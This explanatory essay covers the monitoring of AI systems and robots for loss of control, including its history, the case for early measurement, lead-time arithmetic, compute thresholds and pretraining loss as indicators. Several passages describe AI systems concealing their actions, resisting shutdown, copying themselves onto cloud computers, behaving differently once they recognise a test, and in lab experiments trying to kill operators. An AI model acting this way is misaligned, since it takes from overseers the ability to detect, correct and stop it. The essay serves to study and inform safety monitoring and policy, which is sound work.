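# Monitoring early-stage robots and AI systems to guard against loss of control

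## What is being monitored, and where the idea came from

Monitoring for loss of control means tracking what each generation of AI systems and robots can do, while people can still correct them, switch them off or decline to build the next generation. The aim is to give developers and governments time to respond to dangerous abilities, which regular measurement may detect early if they develop gradually. The proposal mainly concerns general-purpose AI, meaning software that can do many kinds of task, and the robots it runs.

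### How a model is made, and how it comes to run a robot

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units. Numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how developers arrive at the weights in stages rather than writing them by hand. Developers first collect and clean an immense body of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. In the next stage, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts pieces of this material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised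 chips. The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is its training compute.

Pretraining yields a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialized for any task. Developers refine it with further examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or actions and a reward reinforces the behavior that led to good ones. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. Many recent models have learned in this way to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent progress to this later training and to extra computation at the time of use, so an observer who looked only at the size of the pretraining run would miss part of that progress.

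Developers choose the data and the rewards, but they have to test the model to find out what it has learned, and sometimes it is not what they intended. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place instead. It could still find its way around, but it had learned a different goal from the one its trainers had in mind. Researchers therefore distinguish between a system's capability, what it is able to do, and its propensity, what it tends to do.

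A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a model with tools and software that runs it in a loop. The model receives a goal and proposes a step, the software carries out the step (such as opening a web page or running code), and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next one. Developers often use their models this way in their own work, whether or not they have released them publicly. This is called internal deployment, and it means a model can be acting as an agent before outsiders know it exists.

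Language models can also be adapted to control robots. They handle text as a long sequence of small units, and researchers have found ways to put camera images and movement commands into the sequence too. The model then takes in a written instruction and what the robot's cameras record, and outputs a movement instead of a sentence. Bengio and colleagues list Gemini Robotics, Gr00t N1, OpenVLA and PaLM-E among the models for robots. A general-purpose robot is meant to do many tasks in varied settings, and usually has a large model of this sort running it. Robots have lagged behind the software, and on evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that general-purpose AI could not yet do useful household work. But since chatbots and robots increasingly rely on the same kind of model, progress on one can carry over to the other.

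### What loss of control means

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's effective control and that control is very hard or impossible to regain. An agent that deletes the wrong files has malfunctioned, but its operator has not lost control in this sense as long as they can stop it and repair the damage.

There is still no settled definition of loss of control. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) limited the term to cases with "no clear path to regaining control". A year later, Bengio and colleagues limited it to cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which would cover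 an episode from which people later recover.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, reviewed definitions from AI research and from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, found no common one, and proposed three degrees instead. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and of the highest severity, up to human extinction. They worried partly that, without an agreed definition, observers may raise the alarm over trivial events and then fail to recognise a serious one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the narrow 2026 definition, on the ground that catastrophic cases need a different and more urgent response. That makes sense for planning an emergency response,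 but monitoring also has to cover the mild end of the scale, because nobody could use a measurement made after control was permanently lost.

Loss of control also has an active and a passive form. In the active form, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine oversight, such as by concealing what it is doing or making itself difficult to shut down. Someone may have designed or instructed it to do this, or no one may have intended it. In the passive form, people hand over important decisions to a system that does not resist oversight, until they can no longer take them back. This happens because the decisions have become too fast, complex or opaque to check, or because people trust the system and no rule requires them to check. Competition also encourages this handover, since a firm whose rivals let software set prices and order stock within seconds will find it expensive to go back to having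 managers approve each decision.

Most research has gone into the active, unintended form. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) excluded the passive form from *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They assessed whether 19 recent studies of eight properties, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, measured the right thing, covered the whole property and would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last point. They rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, and covers systems only up to mid-2025. Passive loss of control would need other measurements, such as how many decisions people still review, or whether an organisation could keep working if it turned off its AI systems. Laboratory tests of a model would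 not measure either.

Control is also different from alignment. A system is aligned with its developers if it robustly pursues the objectives they intend. Uuk and colleagues point out that such a system would remain controllable, but that developers might also control a misaligned one if their safety measures were good enough. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that must all hold for active loss of control. The system must have the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity to do so. A customer-service chatbot lacks opportunities that a system with access to cloud computers has, even if the same model runs both. A high score on a capability test is evidence about only the first condition.

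### Watching a technology and supervising a machine

"Monitoring" can mean two activities. The first is supervising one system at work, as when an operator reads an agent's log and halts it when it goes wrong, or a technician stands beside a robot with a hand near the stop button. The second is monitoring a technology's development, which means following a series of models and robots over months and years to see where their abilities are heading. Responding to a trend requires measures such as stronger safeguards, a delayed release or a new rule, which take much longer than stopping one system. The two activities are connected, because failures in daily use are evidence about the next generation.

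Monitoring development has four steps: measure, interpret, report and decide. Suppose a company tests whether its new model can rent cloud computers and copy itself onto them. The result is an indicator, a measurable quantity or observed behaviour that people take as evidence of an approaching danger. Someone then has to interpret it. A low score may mean the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers did not bring out its best performance. Next, the finding has to reach people who can act on it, who may work outside the company. Finally, they decide what to do, which is easier if they have already set a threshold, a level of the indicator at which a stated duty or response begins. The lead time is the time between a usable warning and the point at which the dangerous capability exists. If reporting and deciding take longer than that, the response comes too late even if the measurement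 was accurate.

### From Turing to the White House

Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* raised the possibility of machines taking over. The mathematician Alan Turing took up the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning from the same year, in which Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". To choose those moments, people would have to know what the machines were about to do.

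The mathematician Norbert Wiener addressed that difficulty in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He pointed to checkers programs that adjusted their play based on past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener argued that people might in principle understand everything such a machine did, but perhaps only long after it had finished, when their criticism could no longer prevent anything. Human understanding would therefore have to develop in step with the machine's performance. He compared the danger to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense where their limbs are. Likewise, an off switch is of little use to people who "may not know, until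 too late, when to turn it off".

Most of the article is about supervising machines that act too fast for the person beside them. Towards the end, Wiener turned to science as a whole, which he thought moved too slowly for any one person to follow. He compared fifty years of science to a day in an individual's life, and thought each scientist saw only a small part of it. He doubted that rushing to use new powers was always for the better, and asked scientists to imagine where the full use of those powers might lead.

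In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason to fear that the pace would change. He imagined a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called it the last invention that people would need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to a Gizmodo article, quotations usually drop this condition, along with Good's opening claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. If Good's argument is right, the lead time could shrink sharply once AI does much of AI research.

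In 2008 a professional body for AI researchers, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. Its tasks included responding to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Its interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), recorded overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Yet its members agreed that more research into "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion",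 so that technical work could establish how likely one was.

Horvitz and Selman explained why they felt less urgency than the biologists of 1975. Genetic engineering had just made a sudden advance and was under a moratorium, whereas AI had progressed smoothly, at a pace that its own researchers openly found disappointing. That was a fair description in 2009, but it was reassuring only as long as the pace stayed the same, so somebody had to keep checking it.

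Eric Horvitz, who had commissioned the panel as AAAI's president, wanted the checking to continue. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) set out a programme at Stanford University with a standing committee, a public archive and a new study panel every five years. Its list of topics included technical surprises, the accuracy of past predictions about AI, and loss of control, which Horvitz thought worth studying even if the anxiety proved unwarranted. The long horizon gives the programme continuity, but the five-year interval is a weakness when the field moves fast. According to Bengio and colleagues, it took about three years for leading systems to go from being unable to write working software reliably or pass professional examinations in law and medicine to doing both.

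The first of the Stanford studies appeared in September 2016. A month later, the National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report with a passage on "Monitoring Progress in AI". The council suggested surveying experts repeatedly, running forecasting tournaments with money at stake, and analysing trends in publications and patents. It particularly emphasised milestones that might foreshadow a leap in ability, and asked researchers which ones would show that general AI, with abilities as broad as a person's, was getting close. Some named success at broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot cleaning a house as well as a person does. Others looked for a single method that could replace several specialised ones. Still others named specific technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a model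 that can translate English into Spanish learns Chinese to French, or Russian poetry, much more quickly.

Ten years after the list was made, one network design, the transformer, underlies most leading systems and has brought large gains in translation, image recognition and speech recognition. Single models converse in many languages and write code. The housecleaning robot had still not arrived, according to the evidence Bengio and colleagues had at the end of 2025. Researchers had offered these milestones as signs of the same approaching event, but they did not arrive together, so anyone watching only for the robot would have missed the other advances.

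The council recommended that a subcommittee report regularly to senior officials on milestones and revise the list as expert opinion changed, that the government watch progress abroad, and that industry keep the government informed, including about milestones it might reach soon. It did so even though the covering letter called it very unlikely that machines would show broad, human-level intelligence within 20 years. A footnote elsewhere in the document, however, cites a review in which forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a digest by a research institute concerned with advanced AI, reports the council's view that long-term fears about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It also quotes President Obama, who saw some prudence in "benchmarks that would indicate some general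 intelligence developing on the horizon" and supposed that there might be three to five decades in which to watch them.

The National Science and Technology Council also warned that progress might become harder to monitor if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive. In 2016, academics and commercial laboratories that regularly published their findings did most basic AI research. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that outsiders had only limited knowledge of how companies develop, test and safeguard most of the advanced models, and that they knew least about systems deployed internally.

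## Why start early, and what speaks against it

Monitoring a technology early, as the 2016 White House report proposed, means spending money and attention on a danger that nobody can yet demonstrate. The main arguments for doing so come from older disputes over other technologies.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that control "has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling (2018) quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Legislation adds its own delay. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes a "pacing problem", in which legal institutions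 are structurally unable to keep up with technological change.

The argument for early monitoring is that a technology is easiest to control at the start, when people know least about its harms. Monitoring can supply some of the missing knowledge before control becomes difficult. One objection is that this assumes harms can be known early, but Collingridge's dilemma exists because that knowledge is missing. Tests of a weak chatbot, for example, may reveal little about a much stronger successor.

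Collingridge did not think the problem insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out, and his solution did not depend on prediction. According to Genus and Stirling, he advised keeping several technical options open, continuing to search for errors, and preferring decisions with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be wrong. On this view, early monitoring has to reveal mistakes while they are still easy to correct, but it does not have to predict what a future system will do.

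Collingridge also listed features that make a technology hard to correct, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Large AI models already have several of these. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, and found that such costs had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. For language models, the period when correction is easy may be mostly over. General-purpose robots, which few people depend on yet, are closer to the early stage Collingridge had in mind.

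### Acting before there is proof

The precautionary principle, well established in European environmental law and bioethics, holds that scientific uncertainty about a risk is not by itself a reason to postpone regulation. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), which applies the principle to the legal status of AI systems, gives three conditions for using it: the harm must be uncertain, it must be serious or irreversible, and doing nothing must carry a greater risk than proportionate preventive measures. Loss of control clearly meets the first two. Whether it meets the third depends on the preventive measure being considered.

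*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several critics of early action. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate against. They conclude that policymakers should not act on such estimates. Martin Casado, a venture capitalist, would leave existing regulation alone until people understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems.

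Casper and colleagues reply by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. They concede that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as registering large models and reporting test results, because these produce the missing knowledge. Monitoring is a form of process regulation, including when governments do the measuring themselves, as Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed.

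This reply is persuasive partly because some of the critics accept it. The seventeen researchers who wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy" also called for evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that the seventeen gave regulators no particular role in this work. One of the seventeen, Rishi Bommasani, was later a lead writer of a report for California's governor. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended policies designed to generate evidence. So the two camps disagree less about monitoring than about what should follow from it.

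Some companies may fear that if they document dangers, lawmakers could use the documents to justify stricter rules and courts could use them to establish liability. Casper and colleagues answer that stricter rules would then result from persuasive evidence, which is how policy ought to work. That is fair in principle, but companies would still have an incentive not to document dangers. Casper and colleagues also cite legal advice that warns companies against putting design risks in writing, which suggests that voluntary monitoring will miss some of the most important dangers.

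Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. If policymakers act too early, they may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Monitoring eases the dilemma by producing evidence sooner, although they still have to decide before it is complete. Uuk and colleagues similarly think their own "weakly plausible" rating "warrants structured evidence-seeking, not dismissal", but they also advise regulators not to divert resources from risks backed by better evidence.

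### A record from before the change, and harm without a second chance

Showing that something has changed requires a measurement from before the change, and some measurements can't be taken afterwards. For 11 weeks in 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. At the low end, the pace would have barely changed. Researchers can rerun an old model if someone has kept it, but they can't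 observe how its developers worked in 2024.

However, a baseline becomes less useful once models pass nearly every task in the test, because the test can no longer register improvement. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its revised set of tasks contained relatively few that the newest models could not do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Testers can link an old series to a new one by recalculating the trend. METR did this in January for its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. The long-run doubling time hardly changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, so the new tasks made recent progress look considerably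 faster.

Engineers and regulators learn about the dangers of most machines from accidents, but loss of control may be irreversible and leave no chance to apply the lesson. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) points out that researchers can fully observe it only afterwards. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that the case for a strong intervention can weaken as information improves, because an action that would have prevented the harm may no longer work. A good safety record offers little reassurance, since, as Casper and colleagues note, the space shuttle *Challenger* had made nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it.

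Taken alone, this argument would justify precautions against any catastrophe that someone can imagine. Early rules can also be hard to reverse. Bommasani and colleagues use the foundations of the internet to show how early technical decisions can persist even after their risks become apparent. The argument is much stronger for measuring than for restricting, since a government can drop a useless test the next year more easily than it can recover the research or investment that a mistaken ban drove away.

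### How much time an early start buys

The benefit of starting early can be calculated if the indicator grows at a steady rate. Let L be its current level, T the threshold, and d the number of months it takes to double. After t months the level is L × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to T and solving for t gives

time left = d × log₂(T / L).

The logarithm is the number of doublings that remain. An indicator at 1/64 of the threshold has six doublings left (2⁶ = 64), which take 24 months if the doubling time d is 4 months. At 1/4 of the threshold, two doublings remain, which take 8 months. If d falls to 2 months, the 24 months become 12.

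Suppose a government needs 18 months to make a rule. That is quick compared with major legislation, which Bengio and colleagues say typically takes years.

| Level when the government starts | Doubling time | Time left | Margin after 18 months of rule-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 of threshold | 4 months | 24 months | 6 months to spare |
| 1/4 of threshold | 4 months | 8 months | 10 months late |
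| 1/64 of threshold | 2 months | 12 months | 6 months late |
| 1/4 of threshold | 2 months | 4 months | 14 months late |

It is already too late to start when an indicator reaches a quarter of the threshold, even though that level may look reassuringly low. If the indicator doubles every four months (d = 4), it doubles four and a half times in 18 months, so the government has to start before it passes about 1/23 of the threshold. If it doubles every two months (d = 2), the government has to start by 1/512. Halving the doubling time squares the ratio, so even a modest increase in pace means starting at a much lower level.

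Both values of d are realistic. METR's figure for the period since 2023, 131 days, is a little over four months. If time horizons sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic's overall progress has, d would be close to two.

The lead time is also shorter than the time left, because testers need some of that time to obtain and interpret the result. They may also disagree about what level the indicator has reached. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

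### Objections to measuring early

The calculation assumes that people are tracking the right thing, and nobody knows which early features matter. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* finds that existing studies leave open which combination of behaviours would indicate approaching loss of control rather than an isolated failure in a test. The choice of measure can also change the estimated date substantially. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google found in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which at d = 4 shifts the estimated date by about 20 months. This is a reason to track several measures and compare them with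 real work, but a poor reason to wait, because observers learn which measures are informative by following them for a while.

Early measures can also become bad rules that are hard to change. Genus and Stirling note that in the 1930s the findings of one leading authority on environmental lead determined an erroneous limit for safe exposure. In AI, some rules apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute. Bengio and colleagues warn that such thresholds may become less effective now that developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want policymakers to be able to replace the metric as well as adjust the number. Casper and colleagues are less concerned because a badly chosen threshold for registration merely causes some companies unnecessary paperwork, though this argument holds only as long as the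 threshold triggers no other requirements.

Monitoring costs money, which will be wasted if sceptics such as the AAAI panel of 2009 prove right. Casper and colleagues argue that the burden is light, because leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. Secrecy is a harder problem. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect their methods, and published evidence of progress may show rivals what works or prompt them to hurry. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

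Redaction does not fully prevent the effect, because the conclusion alone can change expectations. Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers sometime in 2027. Rival companies and investors can read the same figures. Casper and colleagues suggest giving authorities the full documents and the public a redacted version. That would limit what competitors learn, but outsiders would have to take the most important findings on trust.

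### The *Titan* submersible

Measuring may also replace action. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the same point with the story of OceanGate, a company that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in the *Titan*, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. When critics said the hull would fail, the company replied that acoustic sensors and strain gauges would give warning. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, told management that monitoring was not enough, since the hull could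 fail within milliseconds. He refused to authorise crewed tests until someone had scanned the hull for flaws, and OceanGate fired him. On 15 July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang during an ascent, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. A few more deep dives went well, but on 18 June 2023 the *Titan* imploded and killed everyone aboard.

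Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the OceanGate case that a warning is useful only to people who can interpret it and know what to do about it. Interpreting it takes a mature theory of the system, which OceanGate did not have for its hull and nobody has for AI. They conclude that early warnings will not save us. Their example is laboratory experiments in which AI systems sometimes try to kill their operators. Researchers cannot tell how much such a system is role-playing and how much it is planning, so an optimist can always explain the result away.

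The best reply is that the gauges worked. They gave OceanGate eleven months of warning, but the company had no rule requiring it to act on their readings. A rule could have barred dives after any unexplained permanent change in strain until an independent engineer had inspected the hull, and this would not have required a theory of carbon fibre. Lochridge had asked for something similar, in effect more measurement and the authority to stop.

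AI developers have sometimes acted on rules of this kind. Bommasani and colleagues report that in February 2025 Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards under its existing standard for models that could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to that model without a complete theory of it, because it could not rule out that they were necessary.

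The reply only partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares. A cautious rule will also halt work over false alarms, and a company under competitive pressure may be tempted to loosen it. More importantly, an AI system, unlike a hull, can recognise that it is being tested. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a system which knows this may stop showing the worrying behaviour while keeping the underlying tendency, in which case the test would not trigger the stopping rule.

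### How gradual progress has to be

The case for early monitoring therefore depends on the pace of progress. The indicator has to rise visibly before the danger arrives, and the remaining doublings have to leave enough time to interpret the result, report it and respond. Steady exponential growth can meet both conditions if monitoring starts early enough, but accelerating growth may not. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Six doublings then take under 15 months, instead of 24 at a steady pace. Any number of doublings would take less than 20 months in total, so even a distant threshold would be reached within that time. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

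A sudden jump would shorten the warning time even more. If one new training method multiplies the indicator by 16, it removes four doublings, or 16 months at d = 4. Some apparent jumps come from the way people test rather than from the models, but a real 64-fold jump would use up all 24 months in the example, leaving no time between the warning and the danger.

The first *International AI Safety Report*, in a passage Bommasani and colleagues quote, gave "sudden leaps in AI capabilities" as a reason not to wait for stronger evidence. But monitoring would give no warning of those leaps, which is a difficulty for anyone who relies on the evidence dilemma. The more likely someone thinks such leaps are, the more they should favour safeguards that are in place before any indicator changes, such as limits on what an AI system can access.

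## Measures taken before and during training: compute, algorithms and loss

The first sign of a powerful new AI model is its developer securing tens of thousands of specialised chips and the electricity to run them, which has to happen well before training begins. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why regulators came to rely on this sign. Few companies can obtain so much scarce equipment, so authorities can see who is preparing a large training run. For years, more training compute also led fairly predictably to a more capable model. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining.

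### Estimating training compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it learned from can estimate the compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the network. D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of words into which software divides the text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per weight for each token. Multiplying the weight by an input and adding the result to a total takes two operations, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more.

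Take a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10¹¹) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10¹³), roughly the amount of text that Caputo gives for leading models in early 2025. Its pretraining needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Developers often keep the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) secret, but an inspector can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. Together the chips perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations takes 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and how long they had been running could therefore calculate an upper limit on the compute used.

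The formula covers only pretraining, so any compute used for reinforcement learning is additional. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number used per token, which can be far below the advertised size.

### Why a fixed compute threshold loses its force

Several laws place duties on developers whose models exceed 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. The number of operations stands in for capability, and the relation between the two keeps changing. Researchers find better network designs, better data and better training methods, and the same ability then takes less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put this gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. If a given ability takes C₀ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years it takes

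C₀ / gᵗ.

If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold each year (g = 6), a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. The two-year figure is below even a threshold of 10²⁵. To keep covering the same level of ability, lawmakers would have to halve the threshold every 4.6 months (12 / log₂ 6).

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some of the most capable models in the world. Many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on statements by two Anthropic founders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Outsiders had usually overestimated the amount. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the front of the field without any training run above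 10²⁶ operations, even with no limit on the pace of its research.

Anthropic has wanted lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ since June 2026, so the disclosure also supports its position. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, this tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of progress, after which the threshold would be as outdated as it was before the cut.

Caputo expected compute thresholds to weaken for a different reason. In 2025, pretraining seemed to be running short of good data, which pushed developers towards models that reason at length. Developers did make that shift, but pretraining has since started to improve quickly again, so a compute threshold now misses progress in both reasoning and pretraining.

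A company's total stock of chips is still a useful sign of how fast it can make progress, even though the number of operations in one training run has become a poor guide to what the resulting model can do. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since experiments, generating artificial training data and reinforcement learning all use a great deal of it.

### What pretraining loss measures

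Pretraining loss comes closer to what a model has learned. During pretraining, the network gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets out the standard formula. If the model gave the actual token a probability of p, the "surprisal" is −log₂ p, measured in bits. The loss is the average surprisal over all T tokens of the text:

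loss = (1/T) × (sum of −log₂ p over the T tokens)

Suppose the model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the loss is their average, 2 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is therefore another name for the loss. The loss is also the fewest bits per token, on average, that a program could compress the text to using the model's predictions, which is why researchers often describe pretraining as learning to compress.

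Developers can forecast the loss because it falls smoothly as models grow. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they plan to build. A common form of the curve is

loss = E + A / C^α

where C is the training compute and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The trial runs supply A and α. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the loss above E. A small model that is 0.50 above E then implies that one with 100 times the compute will be about 0.40 above it. Researchers have successfully predicted the loss of a large run from experiments with 300 times less compute.

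Loss is attractive for monitoring because a developer can state beforehand what loss it expects. If the finished base model's loss is well below that, the developer knows before reinforcement learning begins that the model is stronger than planned. The model's abilities are much harder to predict. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposed studying the abrupt appearance of new abilities by loss instead of by size or compute, partly because smaller models can have those abilities too. Loss gives researchers a better scale on which to place an ability they have already seen, but they still have to find out at what loss the next one will appear.

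### OpenAI's curve and the proposal for common limits

AI companies rarely publish their loss figures, but OpenAI's chief scientist released his company's on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) accepted that this would give competitors more information, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

The figures cover 13 models, which OpenAI tested on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Log-perplexity then barely changed for a long time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which is almost three years older, so OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from the later stages of training.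 In 2026 log-perplexity fell steeply, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios of four to ten.

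According to Pachocki, a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and further "transformative capabilities" should follow between 0.70 and 0.68. He does not know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them. At the recent pace, OpenAI's unreleased model was about two and a half months from the start of that range and four months from its end. At the pace before 2026, the same progress would have taken between one and a half and two and a half years, so anyone who had planned on that pace would have lost most of the lead time they expected.

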